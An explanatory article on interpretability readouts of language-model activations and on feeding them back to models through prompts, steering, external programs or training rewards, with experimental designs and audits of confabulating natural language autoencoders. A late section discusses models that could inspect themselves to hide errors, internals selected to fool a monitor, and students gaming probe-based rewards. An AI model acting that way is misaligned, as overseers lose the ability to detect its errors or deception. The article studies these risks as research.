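# Feeding interpretability readouts back to a language model: correction, steering and the risk of false readouts

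## What a readout is and how it can reach a model's output

A large language model turns a question into an answer by passing long lists of numbers through many stages of arithmetic. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those intermediate numbers stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its aim as finding out what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour, which goes beyond watching what it outputs. Interpretability methods convert the numbers into readouts, which are statements about a model's internal state in a form a person can understand, such as a score, a short list of words or a sentence.

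Readouts mostly go to researchers, who use them to audit or debug a model. A readout can also go back to the model while it works, which may correct a mistake or steer the model toward a better answer. But readouts can be false, and a model that acts on a false one may give up a correct answer. How much a readout can help or harm depends partly on the route it takes back to the model, which researchers call a feedback channel. These channels differ considerably in what information they give the model.

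### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers (usually several thousand of them). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps one running vector. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. (Researchers use "activation" for the outputs of other components too, but most of the methods below read the residual stream.)

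Inside a layer two components do the work. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is already at that position. Barez and colleagues write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps for simplicity, as:

new h = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h))

Since every step is an addition, the activation at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix U, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

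In this design, later layers compute with an activation, but nothing prints it as text. Getting a statement out of it takes an extra tool.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) includes a prompt that illustrates what such tools do: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is eight, and the natural way to reach it is to first identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a model takes that intermediate step, its middle layers should contain some trace of "spider", and a good readout should recover it.

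### What each method takes in and gives out

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. In its linear form it takes in one activation h and gives out one number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as activations from correct and incorrect answers. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. For a yes-or-no property, another function can convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can be used as a probability.

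Some probes are more complex. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, read activations at the equals sign of prompts such as "327+471=", just before the model writes its result. One of their probes projects the activation onto a plane and reads a digit from its angle, like the hand of a clock. To detect errors, some of their set-ups train one probe to predict the digit the model is about to write and another to predict the correct digit, then treat disagreement between the two as a sign of error. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes that read the activations across a whole span of text and estimate the probability that the claim in it is a hallucination, a fluent statement with no support in fact.

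A probe measures only the property its designers trained it to detect. One trained to detect wrong answers might output 0.8 on the web-spinning prompt, but it could never output "spider". Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that information can be recovered from an activation, not that the model's later computation uses it.

The logit lens gives out words, and it needs no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as though it had come from the last one:

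logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's own final rescaling step. Sorting the resulting scores produces a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would write next if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face platform, shows what this looks like on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers on display the top entries include "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" turn up after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29.

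The weak point is the assumption that a middle layer encodes things the way the last layer does. Layers also transform the representation as they go, so decoding an early activation with the final matrix can produce gibberish. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues inserts a translation step. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one vector moves when each number in another vector moves slightly. For a given layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute the Jacobian from an activation at one token position to the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. This gives one matrix J per layer, and the lens becomes:

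J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J·h))

Setting J to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, returns the logit lens.

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general tendency to bring up a concept with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general tendency, so the word list reflects that tendency. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, likewise describes the top tokens as what an activation tends to lead to across contexts. A high rank for "spider" on a J-lens list therefore does not mean that "spider" is the next word. On the Gemma prompt in *J-Space*, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and the concept leads the list from layer 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" in later layers.

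The same arithmetic gives every vocabulary token its own direction in a layer, which is that token's row of the matrix U·J. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. Comparing h with only the vector for "spider" makes the lens a one-word probe. However, the lens can show only the model's own tokens, which may be fragments of words. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", where a reader who sees only the fragment "photo" cannot tell which longer word it belongs to.

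Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, do not start from the vocabulary at all. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, many more than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. An encoder turns h into a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. In the standard version, training minimises

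‖h − D(z)‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The SAE produces a set of numbered, unnamed features and their strengths. One common way to name a feature, described in *SAEExplainer* (2026), is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a separate language model to summarise what they have in common. A readout from an SAE is then a list of labels with strengths. For the web-spinning prompt, it might include a label like "arachnids" (an invented example). Such a label summarises where the feature was active in other texts and was written without looking at this activation.

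Two newer methods produce whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

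‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep it readable, they first train both models on text summaries and then penalise drift during later training. The verbalizer also samples its words from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same activation can give different descriptions.

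An activation oracle answers questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build on an earlier method called LatentQA and fine-tune a language model to accept activations next to ordinary text. The oracle's prompt names the layer, then has a row of placeholder tokens, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the second layer of the oracle, at each placeholder, the method adds the activation v from the model under study, scaled to the size of the vector h already there:

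h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training questions cover a model's instructions, yes-or-no properties of a text, and the words just before or after the activation's position. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the same types of question as the standard recipe. An oracle's answer depends on the question it is asked, whereas an NLA gets no question and describes whatever helps reconstruction.

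With either method, the sentence describing the working model comes from another model, so it is not a self-report, even where that other model began as a copy of the working model.

### Four routes back

For what follows, a model "sees" a readout if the words or digits of the readout are among the tokens it takes in.

The simplest way to give a model a readout is to paste it into the prompt as text, perhaps as "an internal monitor detected the concept: spider". The model can read the whole message and use it, ignore it or dispute it. But it can't see where the message came from, because a true readout, a false one and a sentence somebody made up all arrive as the same kind of tokens. The system in *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses an indirect version of this method. It puts evidence from SAE features into words and gives the text to a separate language model, which then revises its prediction about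 a clinical trial, so the activations and the revised answer belong to different models. Pasting a readout into the prompt also makes it harder to verify. Once "spider" is in the prompt, the model's activations will represent "spider" because it has just read the word, so a second readout is no longer a clean check on the first.

A readout's content can also go straight into the activations, without any text. The general name for this is steering:

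h' = h + αv

The vector v is a direction for some concept, and α sets how strongly to add it. A negative α weakens the concept. Barez and colleagues mention two common sources for v: the weights of a trained probe and the difference between average activations under two contrasting behaviours. J-lens vectors and the columns of an SAE's decoder can also be used as v. Gurnee and colleagues also use a more targeted edit, a swap. They measure how much of h lies along the vector for "spider" and how much along the vector for "ant", exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. To edit with an NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrite a description, run the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation, scaled to a chosen strength. Both groups report that such edits can change what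 a model writes.

Under steering, the readout does not appear in the transcript. The later layers compute from altered activations, so the model has no message to evaluate or reject. To test whether a model can still report that something has changed, researchers inject a known concept into its activations and ask it.

A third possibility is for an outside program to act on the readout. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes two versions. In one, a probe scores a piece of reasoning, and the program prompts the model to revise if the score passes a threshold. In the other, the model generates several attempts and the program keeps the one with the lowest error score. Sun and colleagues have the program re-prompt the model only at the step their probe flags, with a short message that the step looks suspicious. In all of these methods, the program doesn't pass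 the score to the model. The model receives at most a request to look again, and it receives nothing when the program only chooses among finished attempts.

Prasad and colleagues use a longer procedure. When their probe flags a claim, the program opens a separate context and asks the model whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and to write the replacement. Other probes grade several such replacements, and the program keeps the best one, which it either inserts into the original text or stores for later. If the program inserts it, the model writes everything afterwards with a probe-selected passage in its context, so the readout reaches the model as text.

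This route can discard much of a readout's content, as when a threshold reduces a score to yes or no. A false readout then causes a false alarm or a missed error, but it doesn't put misleading text in the model's input.

Finally, a readout can act through training. In the same project, Prasad and colleagues use the grades from their probes as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic. Training then adjusts the weights of the model being trained, the student, to make well-graded corrections more likely. The probes read the activations of a frozen base model as it processes the student's text, so the student can raise its score only by changing what it writes. The student never receives the grade as input. After training, the readout is no longer needed, but its influence remains in the weights, along with any errors it contained.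 Of the four routes, training is the only one in which the feedback comes before the answer it affects.

### The same word on four routes

Suppose a model is working on the web-spinning question and its internal state represents "spider". A true readout would be "spider" and a false one would be "ant". A placebo readout would have the same form but irrelevant content, such as "harbour". The table illustrates what each might do and does not report results.

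| Route | True: "spider" | False: "ant" | Placebo: "harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The model keeps 8, or recovers it after a slip | It switches to 6, or keeps 8 because ants spin no webs | It ignores the word, or changes its answer merely because a message arrived |
| Written into the activations | A concept already present gets stronger, and 8 stays | Later layers work out the legs of an ant and give 6 | Nothing happens, or a strong edit disturbs the answer |
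| Outside program with a list of leg counts | The program accepts 8 and sends back anything else | It sends back a correct 8, or picks an attempt that gives 6 | The list has no entry, and the program does nothing |
| Training, with reward for answers that fit the readout | Reward goes to 8 | Reward goes to 6, and over many examples the error may settle into the weights | Reward has no connection with the answer and adds noise |

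The top two rows differ in a way that the "ant" column doesn't show. Pasting "ant" into the prompt gives the model a false statement about its own state, and the question contains the evidence against it. But writing "ant" into the activations strongly enough makes the readout true, because the edit changes the state to match it. The model then computes with "ant", and the only remaining evidence against it is whatever information about webs is left in the rest of the activation.

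## What a readout could add, and how to tell content from format

An interpretability method computes a readout from a model's activations, which the model computed from its input text. Everything in the readout was therefore already inside the model in some form, so it is not obvious how feeding it back could help the model.

Strictly speaking, a model gains almost no information from a readout of its own activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) explain this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* for questions answered YES or NO. The last activation determines the margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the sign of the margin determines the answer. Each step can lose information about which answer is right but cannot add any. A readout is also a calculation on an activation, so the same limit applies, except for information that comes from the tool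 itself. A probe trained on thousands of marked answers contains some knowledge of when the model tends to fail, which the model may never have had.

But information can be present and still be hard to use. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but being told them saves the work of finding them. Villuri and colleagues therefore work with usable information, meaning how well a limited observer, such as a linear probe, can predict a property from an activation. Further computation can increase usable information even though it can't increase total information.

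The model's layout is another reason a readout could help. What a model computes at layer 20 is available to the layers above, at that token and later ones, but it can reach layer 5 only through the tokens the model writes. A readout in the prompt enters at the bottom, so every layer can use it.

So a readout could help if the model holds usable information that its output leaves out.

### Information that the output leaves out

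*Inside-Out* (2025) tests whether language models have hidden knowledge of facts, meaning that some function of a model's internal states ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its observable output. The experiments compare a classifier on the internal states with common scoring methods that use token probabilities. Across three models, the classifier found more knowledge than any of these methods, with an average relative gap of 40%. In extreme cases, a model's internal states ranked the right answer perfectly, but the model almost never wrote it, even over many attempts.

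Forecasting models are a less clear-cut case. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied EF-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis trained to forecast world events. EF-8B gets a question and some news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. These probabilities were too high. EF-8B was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. A probe on layer 21 was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between the confidence and the share of answers that turn out right) was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

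Finding mistakes also requires a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On EF-8B the probe reached 0.756 and the stated probability 0.758, so a program that flags the lowest-scoring answers would do about equally well with either. A conversion table based on past results could also correct the calibration of the stated probabilities, without access to the model's internals.

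The evidence is better for models with no special training in forecasting. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. The probe kept a clear lead after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed a probability. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding lead was small enough to be due to chance. On contest mathematics, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a score based on the model's token probabilities.

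Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from EF-8B's prompts, one at a time. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary runs. The probe's score still moved in these 107 cases, in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them. Here the information was missing only from the written reasoning, though people sometimes count it as hidden information too. The forecast had already used it, so giving it back would probably help someone auditing the reasoning more than it would help the model's accuracy.

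The effect is easiest to see with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text, was asked whether pictures contained a lamp. It answered yes when there was one, but also for all 39 pictures without one. Yet its activations at the image positions distinguished the absent lamp from objects that were in the picture. A J-lens placed the words for those objects at a median rank of 16 out of 32,000, and "lamp" at 111. When asked to choose what the picture showed, for example a lamp or a dog, the model gave the exact answer 75 times out of 78. The test covered one model and a small set of pictures, and a plain logit lens separated the objects just as well.

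### What the visible text already shows

The lamp example also illustrates the main objection to using readouts. Asking the model a different question was enough to get the right answer, without examining its internals.

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions from sets of logical premises. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half had one edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

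Much of what looks like hidden knowledge was already present in the margin between YES and NO, which reached 0.887 without a probe. Valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than broken ones, but every margin fell on the YES side of zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations away from it. Moving the threshold, a single number, raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margins back toward zero. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead over the margin was only 0.008.

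When models wrote conclusions in their own words, the hidden-state probe no longer outperformed features of the visible answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness on a strict standard with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot without a probe.

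Other comparisons mostly agree. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's activations do. On full sets of mathematics questions they didn't, and a probe on a text-embedding model, which only represents the wording of the question, predicted the mistakes equally well. On factual questions a model's own activations had a small advantage over text embeddings, but in two of three models they were no better than another model's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) runs a similar check on methods that describe activations in words. It gives the describing model the original input text instead of the activations, and for some tasks the activations add nothing.

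Something similar could be happening with the forecasters. EF-8B was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt contained the answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could get a good part of its score from that difference alone, although Sarfati and colleagues did not test this.

The objection doesn't cover every case. Qwen3-4B got 82 of the logic trials wrong, and the probe still gave the right verdict on 63.4% of those. Even a readout that only repeats visible evidence might help a model that has failed to use that evidence, much as the worked examples did. Still, the objection means a readout should have to outperform simpler fixes, such as rephrasing the question or adjusting a threshold, before anyone credits the improvement to looking inside the model.

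### How much accuracy a flag can buy

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, a probe flags some of the answers, and the model revises only those. Call its initial accuracy a. The probe flags a share t of the wrong answers, and revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers it flags. It also flags a share u of the right answers, and revision breaks a share b of those. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so fixes add (1 − a)·t·f to accuracy and breakages take away a·u·b:

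gain = (1 − a)·t·f − a·u·b

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula with different letters to study when a model should revise its own work.

As an invented example, let a = 0.7, t = 0.8, u = 0.2, f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are wrong and 700 are right. The probe flags 240 of the wrong ones and 140 of the right ones, which is 38% of all answers. Revision fixes 72 and breaks 14, so accuracy rises by 5.8 points. The table keeps f and b fixed and varies a, t and u.

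| Which answers the model revises | a | t | u | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the probe flags | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +5.8 |
| A random 38% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.38 | +0.8 |
| All of them | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| Those an inverted probe flags | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −3.8 |
| Those the probe flags, with a stronger model | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.7 |

Random flags help a little here because revision fixes more answers than it breaks. An experiment that compared random flags with no flags would therefore show an improvement, which researchers might credit to the probe. The comparison with the inverted probe is somewhat unfair because it flags 62% of the answers rather than 38%. But random flags at 62% would give +1.2, so the harm comes from which answers the inverted probe flags.

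The last row may be the most important in practice. At 95% accuracy there are only 50 wrong answers in 1,000. The same probe flags 40 of them, and revision fixes 12. It also flags 190 right answers, and revision breaks 19. Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a positive gain:

t / u > a·b / ((1 − a)·f)

The right-hand side is about 0.8 at 70% accuracy and 6.3 at 95%. The probe's ratio of t to u is 4, so using it does harm once the model's accuracy exceeds about 92%. Chen and colleagues give a less favorable example from simulated data, in which initial accuracy is 74% and revision fixes 28% of wrong answers but breaks 96% of right ones. Under those conditions, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80, higher than most of the forecasting probes reached, gains at most 0.26 points at the best threshold.

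All of this assumes that f and b stay the same however good the flags are, but they may well change. A probe might mostly catch errors that the model can't fix. Sarfati and colleagues made EF-32B, a larger relative of EF-8B, commit to an answer before reasoning. When that answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time, and the right answer was usually missing from the candidates the model was considering. Revising after a flag is a different task, but setting f = 0.04 in the worked example turns the 5.8-point gain into a 0.4-point loss. The right answers that a probe flags may also be the shaky ones, which revision is more likely to make wrong. Chen and colleagues allow both rates to vary with the threshold for this reason. The wording of the flag could change the rates too, since an alarming message may make a model abandon a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

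These rates are also easy to mismeasure. Chen and colleagues had models revise every answer, and they separated real changes of answer from changes in whether the grading program could find an answer in the text. Qwen3.5-9B seemed to gain 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 0.8 of those points came from cases where the program could find an answer in both attempts. Most of the gain came from first attempts that the program had marked wrong because it couldn't find an answer. When Chen and colleagues kept the model's existing reasoning but forced each attempt to end in a valid option, the gain fell to 5.3 points. That leaves room for some real correction, but far less than the original figure suggested.

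### The four conditions

If an experiment only compares a model that gets readouts with one that gets none, it can't distinguish the information in the readout from the fact that a message arrived. Separating the two takes a true readout, a false readout, a placebo readout and no readout at all. The placebo should match the real readout in length as well as form, with content that is random, shuffled or from another case. Writing A for accuracy under each condition:

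content effect = A(true) − A(placebo)

format effect = A(placebo) − A(none)

They add up to A(true) − A(none), which is all that the simpler experiment measures. Including a false readout also makes it possible to measure risk, since A(false) − A(placebo) is the damage that specific wrong content does beyond that of an irrelevant message.

The worked example fits this scheme if random flags serve as the placebo. The format effect is +0.8 points and the content effect is +5.0. For flags in general, with p for the share of all answers flagged, some algebra gives:

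content effect = a·(1 − a)·(t − u)·(f + b)

format effect = p·((1 − a)·f − a·b)

For the stronger model, which is 95% accurate, the content effect is still positive (+1.1 points), but the format effect is −1.8 points. The probe carries information about which answers are wrong, but the model would still do better without it because revising answers generally lowers its accuracy. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the readout was true.

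Researchers who study other kinds of feedback already use placebos. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether models that write code learn anything from error messages. Its placebo keeps the scaffold of the message and either removes the error content or attaches it to the wrong task. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) matches its placebo to the real feedback more closely. Models write inputs that expose faults in a program, and the feedback lists which faults earlier inputs found. The placebo uses the same template, number of rounds and number of faults, but shuffles which input goes with which fault. The condition without feedback is matched less closely, because it uses a different number of separate model calls. The content effect is therefore better supported than the format effect, which could partly come from the extra calls.

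An experimenter can create a false readout by inverting a score or swapping "spider" for "ant", on easy and hard questions alike. The errors an interpretability method makes by itself may cluster on unusual or difficult inputs, where the model is also least sure of its answer and probably easiest to mislead. A model that isn't misled by planted errors on easy questions might still be misled by these natural ones.

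### Three things "format" can mean

A format effect can have several causes, which need different controls. One is that any message after an answer may prompt the model to try again, and a second try sometimes helps. Asking the model to check its answer, without giving it a readout, would show how much of the effect this explains.

A readout may also influence a model by seeming authoritative. "Internal monitor: error probability 0.83" sounds like a measurement, and a model may defer to it more than to a user who says the answer looks off. An experimenter can test this by keeping the content the same and changing the supposed source. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses a related design, in which models get either real or random scores and the instructions either explain how the score is computed or don't.

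A model also becomes more likely to use a word it has just read, whatever the surrounding sentence means. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail, and traces most of the problem to the message's surface form rather than its length. A similar effect appeared inside the model with the LLaVA pictures. The absent lamp had a median rank of 111 when the question named it, compared with 430 for absent objects the question didn't mention. Naming the lamp made it more prominent at the image positions, with no change to the picture.

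An ordinary placebo doesn't control for this last cause. Suppose that, on the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, the message "an internal monitor detected the concept: spider" helps, but the same message with "harbour" does not. That is a content effect by the definition above. But if "Hint: spider" helped just as much, the model would be using a clue about the question, and it wouldn't matter that the clue came from its own activations. To claim that a model benefits from information about its internal state, an experimenter also has to compare the readout with a plain hint that contains the same words.

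### Should models get their own readouts?

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez argues that interpretability should lead to corrections. Most work in the field describes a model without testing whether the description is right or useful. Barez illustrates the proposed loop with a doctor who asks why a medical model advised against surgery. A second model, the investigator, reads the first one's activations and reports that hair colour was among the factors. The doctor objects that hair colour should not matter, and a software agent chooses an editing tool, changes the medical model's weights and checks the result. Barez treats that result as the ground truth that interpretability has lacked, so a diagnosis counts as correct if an edit based on it fixes the problem.

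That conclusion doesn't follow without a placebo. Random flags raised accuracy in the worked example. Similarly, an edit to the wrong component could happen to fix a fault, or a doctor could catch a mistake because any explanation prompts a second look. The agenda proposes comparing its explanations with several alternatives, including no help and the model's own written reasoning, and counting false alarms. Its baselines don't include a scrambled explanation, which would be easy to add. One of the proposed checks is also somewhat circular, because the system edits the model until the investigator answers "No" to the question about hair colour, then asks the investigator again to confirm the fix. The agenda's other checks, which test the model's recommendations on varied patients and look for side effects, would be more convincing.

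The agenda is a proposal and reports no results. It puts a human expert between the readout and the correction, so it supports acting on readouts more than showing them to the model. The closest it comes to live feedback is a hallucination detector on the model's activations that could mark an output as uncertain, add a hedge to the response or trigger a search of verified sources.

The argument against letting models inspect themselves concerns a hypothetical future ability called hyper-introspection, in which a model uses interpretability tools on its own weights and activations, traces a mistake to its origin and then proposes or makes changes to itself. A model that could do this might fix its own errors, but it might also get better at hiding them. People might not be able to follow changes made by a system that understands itself better than they do. Training pressure makes this worse,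 because developers who reward a model for internals that look good to a monitor may end up selecting for internals that fool the monitor.

Much of this doesn't apply to a model that reads a probe score in its prompt, because such a model can't access or edit its weights. In the argument, self-inspection and self-modification are separate abilities, and the concern is that the same developers are pursuing both. The point about training pressure is more immediate, because developers can already use readouts as rewards. Grading with a frozen base model, as Prasad and colleagues do, partly guards against this, but the model in training could still learn to write text that wrongly gets good scores from the probes.

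Opaque systems are also hard to oversee, and catching deception seems to require some access to internals. That is a reason to give readouts to human overseers, but giving them to the model as well needs a further argument. The hope that readouts will help a model correct its mistakes and the fear that they will help it conceal them both depend on readouts having a content effect. If models respond mainly to the arrival of a message, readouts offer little self-knowledge for either purpose. A model that does use the content can still learn about itself only to the extent that the readouts are true.

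## Audits of how often readouts are false

Researchers have no known correct description of an activation to compare a readout against, but they can check the readout indirectly by comparing what it implies with the text the model was reading. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) suit this kind of audit well because their descriptions include many names, quotations and other details that either appear in the text or don't.

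Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model pick out and judge the checkable claims in each description. Many were confabulations, or fluent, specific claims that are false, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. Most of the false claims were at least on topic. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

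*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often readouts from open models are false. A judge model split each description into single claims and compared each claim with the source text. For the four NLAs Anthropic has released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of the activation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

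An unsupported claim isn't always false. If a description mentions something the model expects to come next, the text so far may not support it even though the activation encodes it. An automated judge also makes some mistakes. But even allowing generously for both, these figures give little reason to trust any single detail.

The same descriptions were still useful, since a judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. This is possible because wrong details tend to resemble the true ones, as "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those are more likely to be true. A person with time can make that comparison, but a model that receives one description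 in the middle of an answer gets the theme and the invented names together. Checking ten neighbouring tokens would require generating about 5,000 tokens of text, at roughly 500 per description.

### Why reconstruction lets false details through

In NLA training, the verbalizer's reward depends on how close the reconstructor's vector, ĥ, comes to the original activation h. With both vectors scaled to length 1 and θ for the angle between them, the basic reward is:

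reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² = −(2 − 2·cos θ)

The description affects this number only through ĥ, so the formula does not measure whether the description is true. Suppose the text is about trademarks and the verbalizer writes "copyright". If the reconstructor produces the same vector for "copyright" as for "trademark", θ and the reward are also the same, and training does not favor the correct word.

A description can earn reward for a false detail. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, may help the reconstructor produce a vector for Korean court history, which is close to the right one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing on-topic false claims hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false ones. Removing true claims hurt more than removing false ones, so the reward favors true claims on average, but the pattern was too noisy to separate true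 claims from false ones in a single description.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether planted errors could be detected, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and real chat conversations. For each conversation, another model rewrote the NLA's description to falsify one claim, leaving at least 96% of the wording unchanged. In one case the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors, and the version closer to the true activation was judged to be the accurate one. This is a generous test, since no human reader could compare a description with the activation.

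The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with descriptions that contained one false claim, where chance is 50%.

The angles explain the difference. The reconstructor's vector for the original description is about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves that vector by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at a right angle to the existing error, so it ends up hardly any further from the true activation. If the angles are treated as lengths on a flat surface, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees. That increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average Denamganaï measured for a false rival. Substituting another activation's description added 23.86 degrees. Under the reward formula, the false claim lowers the reward by roughly 0.0008 and the wrong description lowers it by about 0.46.

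Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim. The reward would therefore usually be higher for a false description in the verbalizer's own wording than for a true one worded differently.

The 60.2% figure is less certain than the geometry because it comes from only 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. The test also depends on the NLA's original description being true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were contradicted or unsupported, so some rival descriptions probably replaced one false claim with another. No judge could do better than chance in those cases, which would pull the score toward 50% however sensitive the reconstructor was.

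In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In a separate test, probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic, which suggests another cause of confabulation. Many details may not be in the activations, and a verbalizer trained to write specific prose would then have to fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

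Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. The reconstructor outputs a single vector, and the best one points along the average of all the activations that fit the description. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which can be pictured as pointing north, south, east and west. A description that correctly narrows them down to "east or west" is informative, but it doesn't change the best achievable reward, because east and west average to zero, as all four do.

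The studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected confabulation to fall, but it stayed flat. Lek and colleagues reran the recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found that confabulation rose. They report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between reconstruction quality and a confabulation index. These correlations overstate the relationship, because half of the index measures writing defects and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The change in unsupported claims, at most 11 percentage points, is more informative. Different models, judges and definitions could account for the disagreement, but none of these studies found that ordinary training reduces confabulation.

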